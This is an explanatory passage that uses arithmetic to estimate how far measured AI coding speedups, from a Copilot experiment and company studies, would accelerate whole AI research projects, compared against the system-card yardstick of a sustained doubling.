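In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new AI models, Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of the speed of AI research as a yardstick. Doubling the speed of a coding task falls well short of that. METR calls developer productivity "an important input" to the acceleration of AI research and development, but researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding takes half of a project's time, the Copilot laboratory experiment's multiple of 2.26 would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.39, and the pooled company multiple of 1.26 by a factor of 1.12. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Limited computing power could reduce these gains further, because researchers who write experiments faster may wait longer for chips. AI could also speed up the other parts of research,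 so a modest coding multiple doesn't rule out a doubling. The trials measured only software work, with tools from 2022 to 2025, so they can't show how close AI research is to a sustained doubling now.
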